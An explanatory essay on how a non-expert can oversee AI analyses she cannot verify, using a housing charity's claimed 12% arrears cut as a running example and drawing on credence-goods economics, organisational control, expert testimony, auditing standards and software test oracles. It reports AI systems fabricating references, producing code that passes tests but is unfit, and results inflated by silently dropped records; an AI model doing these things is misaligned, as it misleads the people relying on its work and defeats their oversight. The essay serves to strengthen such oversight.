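# Overseeing AI work that the reviewer cannot check: judging results when the method is out of reach

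## What does it mean to oversee work you cannot check?

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system, usually with the power to change the system's behavior or its effects. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it roughly this way in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and say its main purpose is to reduce risk. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for uses it classes as high-risk.

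AI systems now write software, analyse data and summarise case files for people who could not have done that work themselves. The reviewer, the person who must accept, reject or act on the output, then has to vouch for work she may have no way to check.

Suppose the director of a housing charity receives an AI system's analysis of 4,000 tenancies. The system cleaned the rent records, chose a comparison, and wrote and ran the code. According to its report, text-message reminders cut rent arrears by 12%. The director knows her tenants and staff well, but she cannot program and has never run a statistical analysis. She must now decide whether to pay for reminders across the whole charity.

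### Method review and result review

A reviewer could check the 12% figure by going through the data, code and reasoning that produced it, which is called method review. In result review, the reviewer looks at the figure itself, or at what happens when the charity acts on it, without following the steps behind it.

Doshi and Moore (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, a taxonomy of work shared between people and AI. One party provides a piece of work, and the recipient may need to audit the process, the output, both or neither. Casual conversation needs neither audit. Ideas for a piece of writing need only an output audit, because a writer can judge an idea without knowing how it arose. Someone who uses an AI adviser to learn negotiation needs to understand how the adviser reaches a position, but may not need to audit the position itself. Data analysis needs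 both audits, a category Doshi and Moore call "expert application". The recipient needs some statistics and some coding to see how the computation went and whether the answer is valid. In their example, an AI system writes code for an economic model of how a market clears. The code may run without an error and still rest on assumptions that nobody intended.

The housing analysis belongs in that cell, but the director cannot meet its demands. Doshi and Moore classify what a task requires, and they also note that a person needs knowledge and skill in a task to be able to audit it, which she lacks.

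Reviewing a method involves several tasks, which *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) lists for scientific work: identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), check that the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. A layperson can do some of these. The director can identify the central claim, but she probably cannot tell whether the comparison behind it was sensible, and the 12% depends on that.

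### The verification dilemma

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this kind of oversight is incoherent for many tasks. Their argument starts from older AI tools that do one task, such as scoring how well two facial images match. An officer who receives a match score does not check how the tool produced it. Evaluators have already measured the tool's accuracy on that task, and the officer's role is to decide whether the score makes sense given information the tool doesn't have.

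A general-purpose system built on a large language model takes over the analysis itself. It can condense a case file or assess a risk in prose, producing the document an analyst would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently. The system's contribution is redundant if she can do that, and otherwise somebody has to redo the work to verify it properly. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

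*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and flight decks, long before language models. A computer that follows fully specified rules decides faster than an operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following the rules. She can only judge at "some meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, she has no sound basis for judging its decisions, and Bainbridge called her task impossible.

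One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand typically takes three to four times as long as generating it. Since generation can be very quick, this does not show that review takes longer than writing the code by hand. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) goes further, claiming that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one's own, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. This is plausible for a reviewer who means to follow every line.

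*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, however, requires only that reviewers can verify an output, which it regards as generally easier than producing one. A developer who could not write an optimal sorting algorithm can still see whether a list is in order and, with a little more work, check that nothing is missing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same point in terms of cost, arguing that people can safely hand over a task if automating it and verifying the outcome are both cheap enough, even when nobody could write down in full how to do it. Its favourable examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs. Its warning examples are the debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash and the drug thalidomide, which people could make well before anyone could verify that they were safe.

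Easy checks may be scarce where people most want help. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), writing about university mathematics, identifies ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument as the tasks for which AI is most useful. It finds no bounded check for any of them, so verification again takes full competence. *HAIF* partly concedes this and recommends that when a check exceeds the reviewer's competence, the team escalate it or train her. If no one can verify the work, it says the team should not delegate it on those terms.

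The dilemma seems right about the tasks Relins and Birks mainly have in mind: synthesis, summary and narrative assessment. A reader can discover that a summary left out a crucial sentence of a witness statement only by going back to the statement. The dilemma is too strong as a claim about all AI work, because some outputs are easy to check and a reviewer who cannot derive the right answer can still recognise some wrong ones. The 12% is an awkward case because checking it directly would take ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system. Here that would be the arrears the same tenants would have run up without reminders, which no rent ledger records.

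### Where a check can move

One response is to move the check from the technical work to something the reviewer is competent to judge. "Audit relocation" is a convenient descriptive label for this, but there seems to be no established literature under that name. The reviewer can check the steps of the work, the finished output, the specification, the consequences or the system's track record.

Method review means checking the steps of the work, and sometimes even experts have to give it up. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof, 1,945,081 lines long, of a theorem in geometry. The paper describes line-by-line human inspection as neither realistic nor meaningful at that size.

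To judge the finished output, the reviewer compares it with ground truth where she has it. Often she has only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she cares about, such as a test score used to judge whether software works. Output can score well on the proxy and still fail at what she cares about. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed their automated tests were often unfit for use.

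A specification states what the work must achieve, so that someone can test the result against it. Machine-checked mathematics shows most clearly how checking can shift from the work to the specification. In Lean, the software behind the Hamilton proof, an author writes a proof as code and the computer checks that each step obeys the rules of logic. Nobody needs to trust the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that Lean establishes only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. A definition may differ from the intended one, or the conditions may be impossible to meet, in which case the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. In a formalisation in kinetic theory, Lean accepted a statement that held only because a class of objects it referred to contained nothing but the zero function, and a human reader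 caught the problem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

Some software engineers propose the same approach. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers audit the specification instead of every generated line, since a team can regenerate the code at will and an error in the specification will reappear in every version. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) applies this to online banking. An AI system flags ambiguities in the specification and a person resolves each one. The method then calls for a proof that transfers obey a conservation rule, and for a check that enforces the rule while the program runs. The person never inspects the code. In the case study, however, the formal description of the interfaces came after the code, although the method recommends writing it first.

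Checking the specification instead of the work still requires expertise, but of a different kind. For the Hamilton proof, a geometer still has to confirm that the formal definitions match the intended geometry. The engineer who timed his reviews warned that an experienced colleague would push back on a weak specification, whereas language models carry its faults straight into the code.

The reviewer can also wait for the consequences. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that oversight after the fact depends on detecting the failure and then reversing it or repairing the harm. A bank that notices a fraudulent payment in time can take the money back. Other failures surface years later, and some produce data that hides them. In predictive policing, officers record more crime in the places where the predictions send them, and the records then appear to confirm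 the predictions.

A track record is evidence from the system's earlier results on the same kind of task. Relins and Birks say that single-purpose tools have one. A facial match, for example, comes with an error rate, a known direction of failure and a research literature. They find nothing comparable for general-purpose AI in policing, where results from one setting transfer poorly to another and a bias assessment covers only one version of a model. The director would learn rather little from hearing that her system had done well on mathematics problems, or even on other charities' data.

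### Why checks fail

Moving a check to a different point in the work helps only when the problem is that the reviewer cannot judge the work at the current point. Checks also fail when the reviewer does not look or lacks authority or access, and those failures need other remedies.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a reviewer is effective only if she has causal power (she can change the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and what to do), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). A reviewer who cannot judge the work lacks epistemic access. One who does not look at it usually lacks self-control or fitting intentions, and one without authority lacks causal power.

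The director cannot judge the work, and a second opinion may not solve that problem. Manheim and Homewood observe that reviewers miss mistakes either because they don't understand enough to find that type of failure or because they are fallible, and that further review helps only with fallibility. Ten directors who cannot read code are no better at finding a coding error than one. She needs training, an expert, or a check at a different level. *Ascertaining Learning* stresses that people judge their own comprehension badly and that the least competent judge it worst, so she may not notice that she needs any of these.

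Even capable reviewers stop looking closely when little happens or when there is too much to review. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When submissions exceed capacity, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), reviewers approve or reject them in batches, or go by the applicant's reputation, and the institution still appears to work from the outside. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice with too little scrutiny, adds to the problem. The remedies are more time, a tolerable workload and a better-designed job, since further technical training would do little for a reviewer who has stopped reading.

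Lack of authority can be hard to see from outside. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an organisation that disregards the reviewer's objections by default. Access can fail even earlier, because an expert with full power to reject outputs can do nothing about one that the routing software never sends her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer, although the study did not test how well reviewers performed.

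These failures can look identical in the records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing. That seems fair, but she may be missing the errors, skipping the check, or not objecting because nobody acts on her objections. The same work suggests measurements that would help tell these cases apart. An organisation can test the reviewer's competence by planting known faults and counting how many she catches unaided. It can check whether she has enough time by comparing her median review time with the time allowed for each decision. To find out whether her objections ever change anything, the organisation would have to trace what became of them.

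## How have laypeople supervised experts without AI?

The housing director's problem is old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Economists, management scholars, philosophers, courts and auditors have worked out ways for laypeople to supervise experts, but some of their methods depend on the expert being a person or a firm.

### Buying work that the buyer cannot judge

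Economists classify goods partly by when a buyer can judge their quality. She can inspect clothes before paying, but she has to drink a wine to judge it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality she cannot judge even after use. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two meanings the term has since acquired. In the first, the buyer can see that her problem is gone but not whether she needed the treatment she got. Her car runs again, but the garage may have replaced the engine when it only needed an adjustment. In the second, she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she received it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. AI output can be of either kind. Someone who asks an AI system to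 fix a broken web form can see whether the form now works. The housing director, who wants a sound estimate of what reminders do, cannot tell whether an estimate is sound by reading it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, modelled the case in which the customer can at least see whether the problem is gone. The customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. The expert diagnoses it and can then supply a cheap treatment, which cures only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which cures either. The customer gets the same benefit from any cure and nothing without one.

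A customer can have a major or minor problem and get an expensive or cheap treatment, and he is content with three of the four combinations. He notices a failure only if he had the major problem and got the cheap treatment, which economists call undertreatment. An expert can also sell him the expensive treatment for a minor problem (overtreatment), or supply the cheap one and bill him for the expensive one (overcharging), and he can't detect either from the result.

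Two rules restrain the expert. Liability prevents her from supplying a treatment too weak for the problem. Verifiability means the customer can prove which treatment he got, so she cannot bill for one she did not supply. For example, a car owner can ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that, if customers are alike and each stays with the expert who diagnosed him, either rule alone is enough for the market to deliver the right treatment.

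Under liability, the garage must return a working car, but the customer cannot see which repair it made. Fitting a new engine when adding oil would fix the problem only raises the garage's own costs, so it does the cheapest repair that works. It may still bill for a more expensive one.

Verifiability works through prices. Suppose a garage makes a profit (price minus cost) of £30 on topping up the oil and £400 on a new engine. It will always recommend the engine. If it makes more on the oil, it will recommend oil even to customers who need a new engine. The garage has a reason to misdiagnose unless its profit is the same on both jobs. Customers can work this out, so a garage does best to post prices that give it equal profits and tell the truth.

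Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. The gap is consistent with informed customers being harder to overtreat, though doctors may differ from their patients in other ways.

Dulleck and colleagues then tested the theory on 936 people who played buyers and sellers. They switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in all sixteen combinations. According to the theory, either liability or verifiability would be enough to make sellers supply what buyers needed. In the experiment, liability was crucial and verifiability had a minor effect at best. Letting buyers recognise a seller who had served them before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied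 too little.

In both the model and the experiment, the seller knows the right treatment but may choose not to supply it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in experts' ability to diagnose. Liability gives a knowledgeable seller a reason to supply the right treatment, but it helps the customer less when an honest garage cannot find the fault.

### Watching the work or measuring the result

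An organisation that employs its experts can also watch them. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asked when that makes sense, starting from a puzzling difference in staffing within the parts division of a large company. The purchasing department had a staff of 22, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped those items employed about 1,400 people, including 150 managers.

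Purchasing agents could choose a manufacturer without knowing whether it ran its factory well. They asked three or four firms for a price, then compared the prices and what they knew of each firm's honesty and past performance. Warehouse foremen had no market price to go by, so they watched people work, questioned them, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day. Judging results took far fewer people, but only because the agents could rely on competing bids for much of the evaluation.

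Ouchi generalised this into a choice that depends on whether managers know which steps lead to a good result and whether they can measure the result.

| | Managers understand the process | Managers do not understand the process |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure the output** | Supervise behaviour or output (the Apollo moon programme) | Measure output (a fashion boutique) |
| **They cannot measure the output** | Supervise behaviour (a tin-can plant) | Rely on selection and shared norms (a research laboratory) |

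In Ouchi's example of a tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every step done properly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down the rules for being a good fashion buyer, but a boutique can measure markdowns, stock turnover and profit margins. Apollo's managers could have monitored the steps or checked the results, because planners could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi says an organisation with that choice will normally take the cheaper control, but a failed mission would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers monitored each step anyway. Checking results is of limited use when even one failure is unacceptable.

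A company can't supervise its research laboratory by rules or by results, because no rulebook leads to discoveries and decades may pass before anyone appreciates what a discovery is worth. So it hires people whose long training has taught them what to care about, and it keeps up customs, such as seminars and publication, that remind them of those values. Ouchi calls this clan control. He thinks people who cooperate must either trust each other or monitor each other closely, and that an organisation can tolerate performance that is hard to judge only if its members want nearly the same things.

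The housing director is in the same position as the laboratory. She could read a log of every command the AI system ran, but she wouldn't know which commands a good analyst would have run, and she cannot measure the error in the 12%. In Ouchi's terms, audit relocation would mean finding some output that she can measure. The charity could get one by running a trial in which it sends reminders to a randomly chosen half of its tenants, although she would have to wait for the answer and would probably need help to set it up. Measuring whatever is convenient could leave her worse off, since Ouchi warns that unreliable measures tend to reward a narrow range of bad habits.

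### Deciding which expert to believe

A juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot set their prices, watch them work or run a test. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over the other without becoming an expert. He identified five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

A novice can listen to two experts argue. Much of what they assert is "esoteric" in Goldman's sense, meaning that she cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. But she can notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one answers every point and the other repeatedly has no answer, that is some sign that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because a well-coached witness can have both and still be wrong.

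Or she can count how many other experts agree. Here Goldman uses probability theory to show why numbers alone may add nothing. Suppose the novice thinks a claim, H, as likely true as false. Expert X endorses true claims of this kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. X's endorsement multiplies the odds on H by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises her confidence from 50% to 80%. If expert Y then endorses H as well, the odds are multiplied again, by this ratio:

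P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is as accurate as X and worked independently, the ratio is again 4 and the novice's confidence rises to about 94%. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 80%. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. Adding a thousand such people would not change her confidence.

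Credentials and experts' opinions of other experts have a related weakness. Goldman treats both as a form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners already accept. If a whole field is mistaken about its own competence, a layperson can't discover this from its diplomas. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, where evidence of real expertise was doubtful despite plentiful credentials.

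Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use a difference like that without knowing any oncology. Such evidence helps less if both experts have something to gain, or if an entire discipline exaggerates its findings to attract funding.

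Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can have. Novices can check some past answers without the expert's knowledge, he argues, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a layperson who could not have chosen the right repair can see that the air conditioning works again. An expert who keeps getting such questions right, where thousands of wrong answers were possible, is unlikely to be guessing. Once the novice has verified a few experts, she has some reason to trust the people they train or recommend.

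A layperson seldom has an expert's track record when she needs it. A juror, for example, cannot go out and investigate the witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman and doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements when experts conflict. That worry seems fair for public disputes in which both sides have credentials and the truth may take decades to emerge. It applies less to a garage that has fixed the same fleet of vans for ten years, because the fleet's owner has seen how well the repairs held up.

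### Judges and auditors

Judges have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Under a test dating from 1923, American federal courts asked whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) replaced that test in a case about Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. Judges were now to ask whether the theory could be tested and had been, whether it had gone through peer review, what its error rate was, and whether the field accepted it. No single factor was decisive. Judges were to examine the expert's method and leave the conclusions to the jury.

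A judge can find out whether a technique has a published error rate without being able to use the technique. Her questions are mostly about how other people have tested and received the method, so they are easier for an outsider to answer. They also have some of the weaknesses that Goldman described. He points out that peer review and general acceptance both rely, again, on the opinions of other experts.

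Four years later the Court made the distinction between method and conclusion less strict. The plaintiff in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and his experts relied on four studies of exposed workers. According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, two of the studies stopped short of suggesting a link between PCBs and lung cancer, the third concerned a particular mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible causes of cancer. The trial judge could therefore exclude the experts' testimony, because no rule requires a court to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

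The majority wrote that conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, replied that they are as distinct as means and ends. The majority's approach is probably more useful to a lay reviewer, because she learns little from knowing that a method is sound if the expert has applied it to evidence about something else. Finding the problems with those four studies took careful reading more than training in epidemiology. The risk is that a judge must rely on her own sense of when a conclusion strays too far from the data to be accepted.

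Auditors routinely rely on work outside their own expertise. To sign off a company's accounts, an auditor may have to rely on a geologist's estimate of an ore body or an actuary's estimate of pension costs. International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620) requires her to evaluate, before the work starts, whether the expert is competent, capable and objective, and to agree with the expert on the work's scope and purpose. She must also understand the expert's field well enough to define the task and evaluate the answer.

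Under the auditing standard ISA 620, an auditor who uses an expert's work considers whether the findings are relevant, reasonable and consistent with her other evidence. If the work depends on significant assumptions and methods, she considers whether those are reasonable too. If it depends heavily on source data, she checks that the data are relevant, complete and accurate. If the work is inadequate, the expert does more work or the auditor makes further checks. She remains solely responsible for her opinion on the accounts. She therefore reviews the results and, to a limited extent, the methods, and cannot rely on the expert's reputation alone.

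### What carries over to AI

Liability worked best in the credence-goods experiment, but an AI system has no money to pay damages and no career to lose, so only the people around it can be liable. A vendor who had to pay damages for wrong analyses would have a reason to test the system more thoroughly. A liable reviewer would have a reason to be careful but would still lack the knowledge to act on it. And an AI system that chose a bad comparison for the rent data may have had no better one available, which is the problem the economists left out.

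Licences and reputation also carry over poorly to AI. A medical licence is informative because long experience connects how human candidates perform in training with how they later treat patients. We lack that experience for an AI system's examination score. Reputation attaches to a product name, and the vendor can change the model sold under that name. Developers train their models towards particular values, which resembles the socialisation in Ouchi's laboratory. But the director did not choose those values, and she lacks the years of shared work that would help her judge whether the training succeeded.

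Some of Goldman's evidence is also weaker when the expert is a language model. Language models answer objections quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right, so a novice learns very little from a confident exchange. Agreement between models may reflect shared errors, because developers often train them on overlapping data and by similar methods. This pushes the ratio in Goldman's formula towards 1. Evidence about interests remains useful, provided that the reviewer looks at the seller's interests. The figures on economic analyses of cancer drugs are a good reason to prefer evaluations that the vendor did not pay for.

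Track records carry over best to AI, which can be tested more extensively than a human expert. Goldman's juror cannot make a witness answer two hundred old questions before the trial, but an organisation can test an AI system on that many of its own past cases whose outcomes it now knows, provided that the answers were not in the system's training data. The organisation has to repeat the test when the vendor replaces the model, which can happen overnight, whereas a surgeon's skills usually change slowly.

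Judges' and auditors' checks on the work itself also transfer fairly well, since they do not depend on who or what produced it. The director can ask whether the rent records cover the right tenants and months, and whether a 12% fall is consistent with what her arrears officers have seen. If the report cites studies of reminders elsewhere, she can read them the way the judge in *Joiner* read the four studies in his case. She would still fail one of ISA 620's requirements, because she does not understand statistics well enough to evaluate the method.

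## What can a reviewer check without the expertise?

Software testers have worked on a version of the housing director's problem since the 1970s. A tester runs a program and has to decide whether its output is right. Whatever she uses to decide is called a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978. A pocket calculator is enough to check a program that squares numbers, but she may have nothing to compare the output with if the program plans delivery routes. Testers call this the oracle problem.

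Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that nobody can have ground truth except in trivial cases. Testers therefore use partial oracles, which can reject some wrong outputs without establishing the right one. Where no automatic check is good enough, a person who knows roughly what the system should do has to judge the output. The director is such a person, and she can use seven kinds of partial check, listed below roughly in order of how much she needs to know.

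Suppose the AI system gives her these figures. It used 3,610 of the charity's 4,000 records. At the end of the quarter, the 1,900 tenants who received reminders owed £220 on average, and the 1,710 who received none owed £250. Since £220 is 12% less than £250, the system concluded that reminders cut arrears by 12%.

### Opening the sources and counting the records

The easiest check is of the citations, and it requires only the ability to read. If the system cites three studies of text reminders, the director looks up each one, checks that the title, authors and identifier belong together, and looks for a passage that supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from sources that exist but don't support the claim.

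The director has to open each reference and read what the link leads to, because a fabricated reference can look real in a list. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, often by attaching real authors' names to made-up titles. Those models are old, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* still found invented references when models could search the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a published surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Some fabricated references have a working identifier that leads to an unrelated paper.

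People who know that AI can invent references still skip checking them. In one survey of researchers, 87% claimed that they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. *GhostCite* (2026) found that invented references change more between runs than real ones do, so a director with little time could run the request twice and first check any references missing from the second result.

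A study can be poor even if its reference passes, and the list won't show which contrary studies the system left out. Checking the references also doesn't test the 12% figure, which comes from the charity's own data.

She can start checking that figure with arithmetic. In *AI Output*, a short piece for internal auditors, Hom (2026) recomputes any AI-produced number that will go into a decision or a report, because language models can get totals, percentages and date calculations wrong. Here the percentage is right, and 1,900 and 1,710 add up to 3,610. But the charity supplied 4,000 records, so 390 are missing. The director should ask for a list of them, the reason each is missing, and the average arrears of the missing tenants in each group.

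Suppose the system dropped every tenancy that ended during the quarter. Of the tenants who left, 200 had received reminders and owed £430 on average, while 190 had received none and owed £250 on average. When these tenants are included, the average for tenants with reminders is (1,900 × £220 + 200 × £430) ÷ 2,100 = £240. The average for tenants without reminders stays at £250, so the reduction falls from 12% to 4%.

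Leaving out cases can make a result look better than it is. In an experiment in *Beyond accuracy*, the language model GPT-4o sorted questions to the British prime minister by topic. Its measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% when the analysis left out questions on which different set-ups of the model disagreed, even though none of its labels changed.

The 390 records might instead be duplicates, in which case removing them would be right and the 12% would stand. If the director goes through the list and confirms this, she knows that no tenancy is missing, but not that the amounts are correct.

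### Cases with known answers

A known-answer test uses a case whose correct answer the reviewer already knows, and the director can make one herself. She picks ten tenancies at random from the charity's ledger, works out by hand what each tenant owed at the end of the quarter, and compares her figures with the system's cleaned data. One tenant started the quarter £40 in arrears. His rent came to £1,430 (13 weeks at £110) and he paid £1,210, so he owed £260 at the end. If the system shows £220, it probably ignored his opening balance, and it may well have done the same for every tenant.

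The reviewer should choose the ten cases herself, because the system may offer ones it handled well. Checking ten cases will probably reveal a mistake that affects a third of the records, but not one that affects one record in fifty.

A right answer can also hide a fault. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but it fails to find 18 or 40, the numbers on either side, because an error in the code makes it skip an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list.

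No such test can reach the 12% itself, because the ledger does not record what tenants would have owed without reminders.

### Changing the input

Metamorphic testing can reveal errors without the tester knowing the right answer, by comparing two outputs. The tester changes the input in a way that should either leave the output the same or change it predictably, then checks the new output against that expectation. Chen and colleagues apply this to a program that finds the shortest route between two points. On a large map, confirming that a route is the shortest is hard. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A program that gives two different distances is wrong, though one that gives matching distances may still be wrong in both directions.

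The director, or a colleague who is comfortable with spreadsheets, can do the same to the rent data:

- Reordering the rows should leave the 12% unchanged.
- Swapping the labels "reminder" and "no reminder" throughout should turn the 12% cut into a 13.6% increase, because £250 is 13.6% more than £220.
- Taking a further 5% off the arrears of everyone who had reminders lowers their average to £209, so the cut should grow from 12% to 16.4%.

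The exact numbers hold for a plain comparison of averages. If the analysis adjusts for rent or household size, its result should move in the same direction by a similar amount.

The colleague can learn more by shuffling the record of who received reminders. She randomly assigns 1,900 "reminder" labels among the 3,610 tenancies and gives the file to the system as if it were new data. The labels no longer show who received a reminder, so the effect should vanish. If the system still finds 12%, the figure comes from the analysis rather than the tenants' behaviour. The code might, for instance, measure arrears just after payday for tenants with the label and just before it for the rest.

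Even when the effect has vanished, chance can leave a gap between two shuffled groups, because tenants' debts vary a good deal. If the debts' standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is £300, the gap can easily be £20, which is more than 8% of the average debt. A 5% gap in a single shuffle is therefore no cause for alarm. Over many shuffles the gaps should average about zero, and only about three in a thousand should be as large as the £30 in the real data.

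The colleague can also plant an effect and see whether the system finds it. After a shuffle, he takes 5% off the arrears of everyone who now has the "reminder" label and does not tell the system. A single estimate means little, because 5% is only about £12. But the estimate should be about five percentage points higher than the one for the same shuffled file before the change, and over many shuffles the estimates should average about 5%. An average of 2% would suggest that the analysis underestimates real effects.

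The colleague should make these changes himself, because if the director asks the AI system to shuffle the data and report back, she gets another result she cannot check.

Some evidence suggests that beginners can devise checks of this kind. In *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) gave computing students with no practical testing experience three hours of training, then 90 minutes per program to devise metamorphic checks. The researchers ran the checks on some 4,700 deliberately faulty versions of five programs. They also measured how many faults a tester would find by noticing crashes alone, and how many by comparing every output with that of a correct program. Depending on the program, an average of three to six checks closed at least 90% of the gap between the two. The students' checks also exposed three real faults in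 the original programs.

But the students knew the algorithms and worked from specifications that the researchers had gone over carefully. The director has no comparable knowledge of statistics and probably wouldn't think of the shuffle herself, so someone would have to give her the list.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested work closer to hers. AI systems can turn a written problem, such as how to ship goods at the lowest cost, into a mathematical model that a computer solves. Li and Hai checked such models against rules that any correct one must obey. For example, a bigger budget can never make the best plan worse. One model they describe breaks this rule, because its result worsens from 3,540 to 3,890 when the budget rises from 200 to 401.

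Their tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the core errors. An earlier method, which flagged a model whenever an extreme change moved the answer by less than 5%, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same correct models. Some changes rightly make no difference, just as extra lorries do not help a firm whose lorries already stand idle. The director likewise needs to consider whether a change should affect the answer before she treats an unchanged answer as a sign of error. Some errors escape every test of this type, including a mistake in a limit that never comes into play in the test cases.

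Checks on prose produce more false alarms. Rewording a question should not change the answer, but a tester may accidentally change the question's meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models. The researchers reviewed 937 failures by hand and judged around 62% to be real faults. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that checking outputs against known answers exposes more faults than metamorphic testing when those answers are available, although metamorphic tests also found failures that the known answers missed. A failed check on a summary or a case report is a reason to look closer, but it does not establish that the work is wrong.

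### A second analysis and a prediction

The director can also give the raw records and the question, but not the first answer, to a second analyst or a different AI system. If the second analysis produces 3%, at least one of the two contains an error or depends on a debatable choice. She will not know which, but she can ask both analysts to explain the difference.

As with Goldman's experts, agreement between two analyses is weak evidence unless they are independent. In the *Beyond accuracy* experiment, eight set-ups of one model gave the same label to about three-quarters of the questions. In 191 of those cases, roughly a fifth, the shared label differed from the one human coders had chosen. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, rank comparisons by how independent they are. They put a separately developed program first, a comparison among existing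 programs second, and agreement among several versions by one model last. The ranking is conceptual, not measured, but it seems sensible. For the director, a university statistician would be a better second opinion than another vendor's model, and a second run of the same model would be the least useful.

Even the statistician works from the data and the question provided. If the director asks whether tenants who get reminders owe less than the others, two competent analysts may both find that they owe 12% less.

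A prediction tests the analysis on records that did not exist when the system did its work. Before the next quarter starts, the director writes and dates a note predicting, from the 12%, that if the charity keeps reminding the same tenants, they will again owe about £30 less than the rest. She checks it three months later. She should predict the gap rather than total arrears, because a rise in heating bills could push up everyone's debts. These debts vary enough that a gap of £20 or £40 would still be consistent with the prediction.

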